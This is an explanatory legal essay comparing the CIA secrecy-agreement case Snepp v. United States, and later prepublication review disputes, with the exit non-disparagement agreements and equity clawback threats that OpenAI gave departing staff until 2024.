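# Snepp v. United States and the comparison with AI companies' secrecy and non-disparagement agreements

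## Frank Snepp's book and the secrecy agreement he signed

In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former analyst for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published a memoir of the fall of Saigon without first showing it to the agency, although he had promised in writing to do so. The government sued, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court awarded it all of his profits from the book, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The case can be compared with the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until 2024, because in both a former employee could lose money for speaking about a powerful employer, even without revealing a secret.

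### The evacuation and the book

Snepp joined the CIA in September 1968, straight from graduate school at Columbia University. He served two tours in South Vietnam, the second ending on 29 April 1975, the day before Saigon fell to North Vietnamese forces. By then he was the agency's chief strategy analyst there.

His book, *Decent Interval*, is an account of that collapse. Judge Winter (1979), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Frank W. Snepp, III, Appellant*, listed its main allegations: that the CIA's reporting from Vietnam was fabricated and distorted, that the agency fed false information to journalists, that some of its officials were corrupt, and that it failed to evacuate its own Vietnamese agents and employees. In NBC's *An Interview with Frank Snepp* (1977), Tom Brokaw gave a figure for the last allegation, that the Americans had abandoned most of the ninety thousand Vietnamese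 who had worked with the CIA. According to David Kurlander, in *An Implicit Obligation*, Snepp accused the ambassador, Graham Martin, of stalling the evacuation and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger of prompting the delay. Jonathan Alter wrote in a 1981 article for the Washington Monthly that the classified papers departing staff left unshredded included thousands of personnel files identifying Vietnamese who had helped the Americans.

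Snepp had first wanted the CIA to investigate all this itself, and after returning home in 1975 he repeatedly pressed his superiors for an internal study. The office of the inspector general, the official who hears complaints inside the agency, told him that his questions were "too complicated". It is less clear how far he pursued his complaint there. The trial judge, Oren Lewis (1978), noted in *United States v. Snepp* that Snepp admitted he had not presented his grievance to the inspector general. Winter, on appeal, wrote that the inspector general had sent for Snepp to discuss the complaint and then taken no action. Both accounts can be true if Snepp never filed anything and the inspector general summoned him. Either way, no inquiry followed. Meanwhile, senior officials were giving favoured reporters their own versions of the evacuation. Snepp resigned in January 1976, by which time he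 had a publisher and an advance.

### What he had promised

A CIA secrecy agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to disclose classified information and to submit writing about the agency for review. Snepp signed his on 16 September 1968. In its opening sentence, he acknowledged that he was taking up "a position of trust". He then promised not to disclose classified information without authority, and to publish nothing about the CIA, "its activities or intelligence activities generally", during or after his employment without the agency's specific prior approval. He also acknowledged that the agency's established policy was to refuse such approval. Read literally, the agreement therefore barred him from ever writing about the CIA, though courts have not read it that way.

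The second promise is usually called prepublication review. It is a duty to submit writing to an employer and get clearance before publishing it. Someone who has promised only to keep secrets decides alone what to leave out, and breaks the promise only if a secret is published. An author who owes review breaks the promise by publishing anything on the subject without it, even if the work contains only public facts and personal opinions. Snepp's duty also had no end date. In PBS's *Interview with Frank Snepp* (1982), he said that he had to submit even his speeches. The Washington Monthly reported that he could not show professional screenwriters a draft of a screenplay about his own case without clearance, but the CIA would not accept rough drafts.

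Prepublication review by a government agency is also a form of prior restraint, meaning a government limit on speech before it is published. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and a free press. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented when Snepp's case reached the Supreme Court, thought that an agency's mere authority to read a critical book in advance was bound to inhibit its author, and that the power to delay publication during the review was itself a restraint. The argument for review is that a former agent may not know which harmless-looking detail would let a foreign intelligence service work out the rest, and that if the agency first sees the book in a shop, it is too late to prevent the damage.

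When he left in 1976, Snepp signed a second paper, a "termination secrecy agreement", with narrower wording. He promised never to reveal "any classified information, or any information concerning intelligence or CIA" that the CIA had not made public, unless the director consented in writing. Snepp took this to cover secrets only, which in his view released him from the duty to submit. That is a generous reading, since the clause also covers unclassified information that the CIA has not made public. The CIA had told him on his departure that his responsibilities were unchanged. Winter held that the two agreements had the same effect. He also doubted that the second could replace the first, because an earlier decision had found that a CIA employee who signed such a paper on leaving got nothing in return for it.

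Snepp also relied on a conversation in 1968. He said he had asked the briefing officer whether the agreement barred him from writing letters home, and the officer had said no. In court he claimed that an officer had let him decide what to release. Neither court allowed such a remark to override the agreement's clear text.

Snepp argued that the CIA had broken its side of the 1968 agreement because it owed him a hearing on the evacuation and never gave him one. In the agreement's sixth paragraph, he had accepted that taking a grievance outside the agency would violate his undertaking, and that the inspector general was available to any employee with a legitimate complaint. Winter answered that the paragraph did not promise a hearing, let alone a favourable result, and that its evident purpose was to keep complaints inside the agency. On this reading, employees agreed not to take complaints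 outside in exchange for access to an official who had no obligation to act on them.

### Marchetti, and why an injunction came too late

A court had already enforced a promise much like Snepp's. Victor Marchetti, who had been executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director, resigned in 1969. He wrote a novel about a thinly disguised CIA and a critical magazine article, and by 1972 he was offering publishers more work. Before he could publish it, the government obtained an injunction requiring him to submit his writing to the CIA first. He appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

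In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Victor L. Marchetti, Appellant*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) upheld the order in substance. He reasoned that the director of the CIA had a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and that a secrecy agreement was a sensible way to carry it out. Marchetti could have declined to sign, but he would not then have had the job or access to the secrets. Under Haynsworth's ruling, however, the CIA could refuse approval only for information that was classified and not already public. It had to answer within thirty days, and an author who was refused could go to court. Marchetti kept the same right as any other citizen to criticise the agency. He had also signed an oath when he resigned, but Haynsworth would not have enforced it against unclassified information.

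The right to go to court was limited, because the author had to bring the case and a judge would ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be secret. Judge Craven, who otherwise agreed, objected that this would protect "the frivolous and the absurd" along with real secrets. Later events give his worry some support. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first demanded 339 deletions from the book that Marchetti went on to write, then dropped about half of them after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers, leaving 168.

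An injunction of this kind is useful only if the government hears of a book in time. Snepp knew what had happened to Marchetti and took care to avoid it. He met his contacts from Random House, his publisher, on park benches, in restaurants and in the public library. The CIA knew that he was writing something, and in May 1977 he met its director, Admiral Stansfield Turner. The agency later maintained that he had promised Turner the manuscript. Officials raised the possibility of an injunction with the Department of Justice but, according to the government's evidence, dropped the idea because they believed him. By the time the press report *CIA Charges Agent-Author Violated Oath* (1977) appeared on 19 November, copies were on their way to bookshops, and a Justice Department spokesman said that the government would not try to stop them. The journalist Anthony Lewis explained in *Snepp* (1980)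 that the government instead sought a financial penalty that would discourage others.

Whether Snepp lied to Turner is still debatable. According to The Washington Monthly, Turner admitted under oath that Snepp had said only that he would "abide by his secrecy agreement", and Snepp claims he meant the 1976 one. The magazine also cited CIA documents, dated three days after the meeting, which show that the agency already expected him not to submit the manuscript. If so, the claim that officials held back because they trusted him looks weaker. Snepp's later memoir does not help his case much, however. After the meeting, a CIA lawyer wrote to him to confirm that he had to clear the manuscript and to say that his assurances had settled the matter. Snepp chose "to stay silent", as the Los Angeles Times (1999) recounted in a review of the memoir, and let the agency go on believing something he knew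 to be wrong.

Snepp withheld the manuscript from review because other former officials had published unreviewed books about the CIA without being sued, and because he expected the censors to cut his heavily. He also wrote in *Decent Interval* that the agency had "forfeited the right to censor me" by leaking self-serving accounts of Saigon's last days.

### The suit in the lower courts

The government sued Snepp on 15 February 1978. It asked the court to declare that he had broken his duties, award damages, and issue an injunction covering his future writing. It also asked for a constructive trust over his earnings from the book. Under a constructive trust, a court treats money gained by a wrong as held for the wronged party, who may then collect it.

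Two weeks later a reporter asked President Jimmy Carter how the suit could encourage whistleblowing, when his administration was proposing a Special Counsel to protect civil servants who expose wrongdoing. Carter (1978), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he did not regard Snepp as one of the great whistleblowers. He said Snepp had voluntarily signed a contract to let the CIA examine his book, had confirmed it with the director, and ought to honour it. He also did not believe Snepp had revealed anything that would improve the security services or protect Americans' civil rights. This second reason is weak, because Carter had just said that he had not read the book and did not know its substance. The first is a fair ground for a lawsuit, but it does not settle whether Snepp exposed wrongdoing, since a book can do that and still breach a contract. Carter also warned of former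 employees "revealing our Nation's utmost secrets", but he was describing what might happen if everyone felt free to write, and the government never accused Snepp of revealing such secrets.

Snepp's lawyers asked the government in a written question whether it contended that *Decent Interval* contained classified information, or any information about intelligence or the CIA that the agency had not made public. The government replied that "for the purpose of this action" it did not. This was a litigating position, not a finding about the book's contents. The judge relied on it to stop the defence from exploring at trial whether the book contained anything classified.

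Lewis heard the case in Virginia in June 1978. He dismissed the jury because he saw no material fact in dispute, and found that Snepp had broken his agreement "willfully, deliberately and surreptitiously". Snepp had led Turner and a CIA lawyer to believe he would submit the manuscript while secretly arranging to publish it. Lewis also found that Snepp had written for personal gain, citing his admission that he had received about $60,000 in advances. (The Washington Monthly later gave the advance as $22,000.) Lewis accepted Turner's evidence that foreign sources and intelligence services were losing confidence in the CIA's ability to keep secrets, though Turner had called Snepp's book only one of several causes. Nobody could put a figure on the damage, and Lewis thought a token award would be a licence to keep breaking the law, so he imposed the constructive trust and ordered Snepp to submit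 his future writing about the CIA.

In March 1979 the Fourth Circuit agreed with most of this. It held that Snepp had broken a valid contract, and it upheld the injunction. But Winter, writing for the majority, removed the constructive trust because that remedy depended on a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty owed by someone in a position of trust. In Winter's view, Snepp owed that duty for classified information but had a First Amendment right to publish everything else, and his promise to submit that other material first was an ordinary contractual promise. The government had found no case in which a duty to ask an employer's permission was fiduciary. If it withdrew its concession and proved that the book contained secrets, the constructive trust would be available.

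The government could still seek money damages. It could recover nominal damages, a token sum that marks a breach without measuring any loss, and it might also win punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Punitive damages are rare in contract cases, but Winter thought that Snepp's assurances to the CIA could amount to deceit. He left it to a jury to decide whether they did and how much Snepp should pay. Punitive damages matched the government's stated aims of punishment and deterrence, whereas a constructive trust exists to undo an unjust gain.

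Judge Walter Hoffman dissented on this point. He wrote that the 1968 agreement was "no ordinary contract" and that the trust the CIA had placed in Snepp covered his duty to submit his writing for review as well as his duty to keep secrets. He also had practical objections to punitive damages. The government had never asked for them and had conceded that it could not prove any monetary loss, which some states require before punitive damages can be awarded. Even if a jury awarded them, Hoffman suspected that Snepp might have no money left to pay them, or that a publisher might quietly pay them for the next author.

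## Why the Supreme Court gave the government his profits

On 19 February 1980 the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit and restored the constructive trust. The remedy depended on whether Snepp's promise to submit his book was part of his fiduciary duty or an ordinary contract term. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of his own in the matters they have entrusted to him. Trustees owe this duty to the people whose money they manage. Employees owe a narrower version to their employers, so an engineer may not sell the company's secret designs. When nobody can prove a loss, a person who breaks an ordinary contract owes almost nothing, but a disloyal fiduciary must still give up whatever he gained, which a court can collect through a constructive trust.

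### The majority's argument

The majority began by noting that Snepp's agreement called his job a position of trust. At trial, he had accepted that the job gave him frequent access to classified information. In a footnote, the Supreme Court added that his duties and access could have created a trust relationship even without the signed agreement.

The agreement spelled out what this trust required, including that Snepp submit anything he wrote about the agency for review. He therefore broke the trust when he skipped review, whatever the book contained. The government did not deny that he had a general right to publish unclassified information, and the majority saw no conflict between that right and the duty to submit his work. In its view, Snepp did wrong by deciding alone what was safe to publish, because that put the secrets he knew at risk of disclosure even if he judged every detail correctly.

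The majority also found real harm. Foreign agents and allied services would stop supplying information if they doubted that the CIA could keep it secret, and a book could raise that doubt without revealing any secrets. The majority therefore gave weight to "the appearance of confidentiality" as well as to secrecy itself, and it treated Turner's evidence about nervous sources as undisputed.

Ordinary damages were useless because nobody could put a price on the harm. The majority called nominal damages "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one". It thought punitive damages were speculative and might be out of proportion to both the government's loss and Snepp's gain. To win them, the government would have to prove his misconduct at a trial, probably before a jury, while his lawyers demanded evidence about the agency's confidential affairs. William Colby, a former CIA director, had described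 the same problem in criminal cases, which the government dropped because presenting the evidence in open court could do too much damage. If the government could sue only at that risk, the majority reasoned, it had "no remedy at all". With a constructive trust, the government has to prove only that the author published without clearance and how much he earned. The majority thought this was also fair to authors, because they would lose only what they gained from the breach, and nothing if they obtained clearance.

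Snepp's main argument in the Supreme Court was that his agreement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority rejected this argument in its third footnote, which later courts have relied on heavily. It noted that Snepp had signed voluntarily, did not claim duress, and had reaffirmed his obligation when he left the CIA. The majority added that the CIA could have placed reasonable restrictions on its employees' speech even without an express agreement, and that prepublication review was a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest.

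The majority also denied that it was letting the CIA censor anyone. It wrote that if Snepp had submitted the manuscript and he and the agency had failed to agree on cuts, the agency would have had to ask a court for an injunction. That is more favorable to authors than the *Marchetti* ruling, which left it to the author to sue.

### Stevens's dissent

Stevens, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, accepted that Snepp had broken his promise and that a constructive trust would have been right if he had profited from confidential information. But the government had conceded that the book contained none, so Snepp had not breached the confidence that the agreement existed to protect. Stevens considered the duty to submit the book for review a contractual promise that supported the duty of confidentiality, and he found nothing in the common law that made such a promise a fiduciary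 duty.

Stevens added that no statute provided for this remedy and that neither of Snepp's agreements mentioned it, since they listed only dismissal and criminal penalties. The majority replied that it need not consult the common law, because the written agreement itself defined the duty. That reply is incomplete, because the agreement defined Snepp's duty but did not provide that he would forfeit his earnings if he breached it. Stevens pointed out that only the common law could supply that remedy.

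Justice Stevens argued in dissent that Snepp's profits did not come from the breach. The CIA could lawfully have cut only classified material, and the government conceded that the book contained none, so the agency would have had to clear it "in precisely the same form as it now stands". Snepp would then have sold the same book and earned the same money, so handing over his profits would unjustly enrich the government. The majority did not really answer this argument. It could have replied that by skipping review Snepp avoided a delay, some wrongful cuts and the cost of fighting them, but those savings are hard to equate with everything the book earned.

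Stevens also found the evidence of harm unconvincing. Turner had blamed the harm on Snepp's book and others like it, but the trial judge stopped Snepp's lawyers from asking which other books Turner meant, or whether particular sources had stopped cooperating because of *Decent Interval*. Turner testified that the damage came mainly from the exposure of sources and methods. That information is classified, and the government had conceded that Snepp's book contained no classified information. The majority objected that the record did not support Stevens's doubts, but this is a weak objection because the judge had blocked questions that might have produced such support.

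Stevens also did not think that a trial for punitive damages would endanger secrets. Under Winter's ruling, the government had to show only that Snepp had deceived the CIA about submitting the manuscript and that the CIA had relied on his statements. Stevens may have been a little too confident, since Snepp's lawyers would surely have asked for internal papers on whether officials had believed him. But a judge could have dealt with that when it arose. Courts also traditionally granted a remedy such as a constructive trust only after finding that damages were inadequate.

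### The rule of reason and footnote 9

Stevens also questioned whether a court should enforce the duty to submit at all. He compared it with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival after leaving. Courts test such promises by a "rule of reason" dating to the 1711 English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds*. The promise must be reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, and the public interest must not outweigh that interest. It must also last no longer and cover no wider an area than is needed to protect the employer.

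Snepp's promise had no end date and covered the whole subject of intelligence. Stevens cited decisions in which courts had refused to enforce non-competes that lacked limits in time or place. Given the national interest in an effective intelligence service, he was "not prepared to say" that prepublication review was an intolerable restraint. But he thought a court might well refuse to enforce the promise where the government admitted that no secret had been revealed.

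The majority answered in its ninth footnote that private law meant to preserve competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director makes under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. It also accused Stevens of splitting one agreement into two unrelated promises. CIA contracts and private ones do serve different purposes, but Stevens had borrowed a test from private law, whether a restriction goes further than its purpose requires. The fact that Congress set the purpose does not show that a lifelong promise is necessary to achieve it. By setting CIA contracts apart from private ones, the footnote also makes the decision harder for an ordinary company to rely on.

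### How the Court took the case

The government urged the Supreme Court to deny Snepp's petition. It also filed a cross-petition seeking a constructive trust over his profits, to be considered only if the Court took up his petition, and said that the remedy it already had "appears to be sufficient in this case". The Court granted both petitions, ruled against Snepp on his in the footnote on prior restraint, and gave the government the constructive trust. The opinion was unsigned, and the Court decided the case by six votes to three without full briefing or oral argument. Stevens could find no earlier case in which the Court had decided a conditional cross-petition when it thought the main petition did not deserve a hearing.

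The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States (1980)* gives an explanation drawn from Snepp's later book, *Irreparable Harm*. The justices at first voted to reject both petitions, and only Lewis Powell, a former intelligence officer, objected. He drafted a dissent in favour of the constructive trust, and it became the opinion of the Court after enough of his colleagues came to agree with it. Snepp is not a neutral source, but his account would explain why the Court was so much more eager for the remedy than the government was.

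Accounts of the case commonly put the amount Snepp surrendered at about $300,000, though the opinion gives no total. The injunction covering his future writing also stayed in force.

### The spread of prepublication review

In 1980 only two intelligence agencies, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), required former employees to submit their writing for review. By 2019 all seventeen did so for at least some staff, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University. The brief traces much of the growth to the Reagan administration, which in 1981 introduced a standard form that imposed lifetime review on people with access to "sensitive compartmented information", closely guarded material about intelligence sources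 and methods. Two years later Reagan ordered all intelligence staff with such access to sign a similar form. He suspended that part of the order after Congress objected, but agencies kept using the 1981 form. The CIA reviewed about 1,000 pages a year in the mid-1970s and 150,000 in 2014.

These figures come from opponents of the system, but the agencies' own instructions also show how much it covers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance page, *PrePublication Review*, lists social media posts, podcasts, fiction, book reviews, and résumés posted on public websites among the things that may need clearance.

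The government has used the *Snepp* remedy sparingly, and mostly against well-known critics. An exception was a former CIA officer who wrote under the name Ishmael Jones. He submitted his manuscript but published it in 2008 after the agency refused clearance. A federal judge held him liable (Aftergood, 2011, *CIA Wins Ruling in Prepublication Review Dispute*).

Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA surveillance documents in 2013, published a memoir in September 2019 without submitting it for government review. The government sued the day it appeared. According to TechYes' *The US government is suing Edward Snowden for his book profits*, the government sought all the proceeds but did not try to stop the release. The court ruled for the government and in 2020 entered a judgment for more than $5 million from the book and paid speeches. Snowden was living in Russia, which made the money harder to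 collect.

John Bolton's case was less clear-cut because he had taken part in the review. Bolton, formerly President Trump's national security adviser, spent months revising his memoir with Ellen Knight, a career official. *The Court Where It Happened*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, recounts that Knight told him on 27 April 2020 that in her judgment the book no longer contained classified information. He never received written clearance. Another official, Michael Ellis, began a second review in May, and Bolton's publisher released the book before Ellis had finished. The government tried to block publication and then sued for the proceeds.

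In October 2020 Judge Royce Lamberth refused to dismiss the suit against Bolton. Bolton argued that he did not have to submit material for review if he had no reason to think it sensitive. Lamberth replied that if the government could make Snepp submit everything he wrote about intelligence, it could make Bolton submit writing on the narrower subject of sources and methods. He also held that a constructive trust only took away an unjust gain and so did not punish speech. Bolton had signed a form assigning the government any royalties from an unauthorised disclosure. Snepp's agreements contained no such clause, so one of Stevens's objections was much weaker in Bolton's case. Lamberth never had to decide whether Bolton owed the money, because the Justice Department dropped the case in June 2021.

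### *Edgar v. Haines* and the arguments over review

Snepp, Snowden and Bolton had all published without clearance. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials challenged the review system itself. They sued the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. They argued that the Supreme Court in *Snepp* had dealt with the First Amendment only in passing and had never considered whether the rules were clear enough or the time limits short enough.

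Four of the five had submitted books, and their experiences are the best evidence against the system. Melvin Goodman waited eleven months for the CIA to clear a book. Mark Fallon waited about seven for the Defense Department, and said it cut some material already published in unclassified congressional reports. Richard Immerman appealed cuts to his history of the CIA and was eventually allowed to print about 80 percent of what the reviewers had first removed. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court tested. But if Immerman's figure is right, the reviewers first cut far more than the agencies were willing to defend, much as they had with Marchetti's book.

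In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, Niemeyer (2021) upheld the government's prepublication review system for the Fourth Circuit. He compared it to a funnel, in which authors must submit a great deal because any of it might contain a secret, but reviewers may remove only what is classified or otherwise protected. Even public information can be a problem, because a former official who repeats a leaked claim makes it more credible and may in effect confirm it. Niemeyer read *Snepp* as a reasonableness test that weighs employees' interest in speaking against the government's interest in doing its work. He added that the plaintiffs had waived their right to challenge the basic duty to submit when they signed their agreements.

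He agreed that the rules could deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, which was enough to let the five sue, but not to win. They had asked him to strike down whole sets of rules, and he held that a few slow reviews could not justify that when the rules set target times. He did not decide whether those reviews had taken too long, so an author could still sue over a single delay. He answered the complaint of vagueness by saying that phrases such as "pertains to" were broad but referred to identifiable subjects such as national security. On 23 May 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

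In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee also noted a perception that review could be unfair and untimely, and asked for a common policy. Two years later, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2018) found that the policy was still unfinished. Critics also suspect political bias. The Intercept (2019) contrasted the many blacked-out passages in a memoir by Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent critical of the CIA's interrogations, with the lighter treatment that books defending the government seemed to get. A few memoirs cannot establish a pattern of bias, since the critical ones may have contained more secrets. Bolton's case is stronger evidence of bias, because the second review began after a career official had found nothing left to remove.

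### The 2024 directive and a threat of prosecution

The common policy was finally issued in July 2024 as Intelligence Community Directive 711. Authors must submit for review material that a "fully-informed person" with access to classified intelligence might reasonably think contains or derives from it. Agencies should aim to finish within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book, and must allow an appeal. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* welcomed the narrower standard but called the lack of firm deadlines a "fatal flaw", because an agency can still delay a book by waiting.

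The ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) says that authors need not submit material if they have a factual basis for believing that an informed professional would not consider it classified, such as a passage that only repeats an official disclosure. This was a response to readers who objected that no author can know what a fully informed person would think. Authors who skip review remain responsible for any secret they publish. The change returns to authors some of the judgment that the *Snepp* majority thought too dangerous to leave to them. However, the directive does not alter agreements already signed, although signers may ask to replace them, and it gives authors no rights enforceable in court. It was still on ODNI's official list in July 2026.

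That same month the Justice Department threatened criminal prosecution if HarperCollins published a CIA memoir by Zachary Young (Flood, 2026, *DOJ threatens criminal prosecution if publisher proceeds with Zachary Young spy memoir*). This went further than its action against Snepp, whose publisher it had left alone. HarperCollins paused the book amid a dispute over prepublication review, and Young called the threat "a blatant intimidation tactic".

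## OpenAI's exit agreements compared with the CIA's

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also put former employees' money at risk over what they said in public. It did this through a private contract that it gave people as they left, and the money was pay they had already earned.

A nondisclosure agreement is a promise to keep specified information confidential. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a party, even by stating opinions or public facts. A former employee who repeats a complaint from a newspaper may well disparage the company without disclosing anything. Snepp had agreed to keep the CIA's secrets and let it review his work before publication, but he never promised not to criticise the agency.

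OpenAI's staff, like those of many start-ups, receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work, and someone who leaves too early gets none. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up pay he had not yet earned. People in the industry think of vested equity much as they think of salary already in the bank. In an equity clawback, the company that granted vested equity cancels it or threatens to.

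### What departing staff had to sign

In May 2024, the week two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the company's exit agreement. The agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign it or violated it could lose all their vested equity.

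Five days later Vox published key documents on how the arrangement worked. Under the rules of the holding company that handled staff equity, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. OpenAI's version also banned criticism of the company and required employees to keep the agreement secret. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the signature was due within the seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

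One former employee declined the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional chances for a private company's shareholders to sell their shares for cash. Equity that can never be sold is worth little, so being excluded from these sales could hurt almost as much as having the equity cancelled.

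Some limits on selling shares are ordinary. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Fortune that he had about $700,000 in shares he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. He still called the leading AI companies overvalued (Roytburg 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). That kind of waiting period does not depend on what the shareholder says, but OpenAI's 2024 exit papers made the chance to sell depend on signing a promise of silence.

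*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements since 2017. It also quoted a clause that made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke their promises, which in principle could exceed everything they owned. The ban covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A lawyer could argue that a sober warning about safety is not calculated to harm anyone's reputation. One signer commented that it had seemed absurd to think OpenAI could sue over a true and reasonable remark. But few people with millions of dollars at stake would want to test that in court.

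### Kokotajlo's refusal and the withdrawal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance. He resigned two years later because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put about $2 million in equity at risk, according to TIME. He estimated that this was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality promises he had made on joining, but by refusing to sign he kept the right to voice opinions and discuss public facts.

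OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people did not sign. Sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision on cancelling equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

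The leaked documents made this harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Altman had signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023. These contained the 60-day rule and also allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to choose who could take part in share sales. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature doesn't quite show that, since chief executives sign long documents they have not read closely. Kwon's signature is more damaging because his letter stated the threat in one plain sentence.

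On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. On those terms Kokotajlo should have kept his units. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

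The release left some questions open. One recipient realised that they were still forbidden to mention the agreement, so they could not announce their release without asking permission. Another pointed out that the contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, and the company had sent only an email. OpenAI also told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this did not make clear whether their ability to sell depended on what they had signed.

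### The arguments people made in 2024

Critics of the exit agreements argued mainly from contract, labour and securities law. None of the commentators discussed here cited *Snepp*, and the case seems to have played no part in the debate. The comparison is therefore structural, between two ways of attaching a financial cost to speech.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* came closest to this comparison. It likened the ban on revealing the agreement to the secret orders that American intelligence agencies serve on telecommunications companies. A company that receives such an order for customer data usually may not disclose it, so some companies publish a statement that they have never received one and remove it if they do. The post invited former OpenAI staff to announce that they were free to speak, which would make the silence of the others more informative. This analogy fits the ban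 on revealing the agreement better than *Snepp* does. Everyone could know that Snepp had signed a secrecy agreement and judge his silence or praise accordingly, whereas readers of a former OpenAI employee's bland farewell message had no warning that an agreement might have constrained it.

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, written by a lawyer not licensed in California, gave the most developed legal argument. A contract requires each side to give something of value. An employer can usually impose new terms on a current employee because continued employment counts as something of value. Vested equity already belongs to the employee, so letting the employee keep it gives them nothing new in return for a new promise. The lawyer also thought staff who had agreed to sign a "general release" had not agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism, since the term does not ordinarily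 include one.

The lawyer, who had seen only press reports of the contracts, allowed that the exit agreements might be binding for either of two reasons. The employment contract might have defined a general release unusually broadly, or OpenAI might have offered something extra in return, such as a promise not to disparage the employee. The second possibility gives some legal importance to the exception for mutual agreements, which had the best claim to be binding.

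### Two promises, point by point

The First Amendment applied to Snepp's agreement because the CIA is part of the government, but it does not apply to a private company enforcing its own contract. This did not leave OpenAI's staff worse off than Snepp, because his constitutional argument failed and ordinary contract defences suited their facts much better than his.

The main difference is when people signed and what they received in return. Snepp made his promise on his first day, before he knew any secrets, and received a job and access to them in return. OpenAI presented its terms when employees were leaving. Its agreements look more like the one Snepp signed on leaving in 1976 than the one he signed in 1968, and the courts had already doubted that a CIA employee received anything for a promise of that kind. OpenAI could answer that its equity rules had mentioned a release from the start.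 This is a fair point about the release, but a much weaker one about the ban on criticism, which those rules did not spell out.

The promises also restricted different things. Snepp had to submit everything he wrote about intelligence to the CIA, including praise, but could then publish whatever was unclassified, however hostile. OpenAI's exit agreement required no review but barred former employees from publishing criticism of the company. Prepublication review delays a critical book and may wrongly remove some pages, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids publishing it.

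The CIA wanted to protect sources who could be killed if they were exposed. AI companies also have secrets worth protecting, but nondisclosure agreements already cover them. A non-disparagement agreement adds protection only for the company's reputation, and it may add less than critics supposed. A signer who later worked on AI evaluations commented in 2024 that confidentiality was the greater constraint, because it covered anything a person had seen inside the company. Confidentiality rules also outlasted the exit agreements. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said they were fired because of their commitment to safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's reply that they had broken policies on "handling sensitive information" and that the matter had nothing to do with speaking out.

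The government had to sue Snepp and prove the breach before it could collect any money, and an author who submits a manuscript can ask a judge to review the CIA's cuts. OpenAI's papers allowed the company to cancel a former employee's units or leave that person out of a share sale without going to court. The former employee would then have had to find a lawyer and sue to undo it.

### The size of the penalty

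Suppose three former employees each hold $2 million in vested equity. One writes a critical book that earns $100,000, another publishes a critical essay for nothing, and the third writes a critical bestseller that earns $3 million. A constructive trust takes only what the author earned from the breach, so it would take $100,000 from the first, nothing from the second, and $3 million from the third. A clawback would take the $2 million in equity from each of them.

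| Publication | Constructive trust takes | Equity clawback takes |
|---|---|---|
| Book earning $100,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Free essay | Nothing | $2 million |
| Book earning $3 million | $3 million | $2 million |

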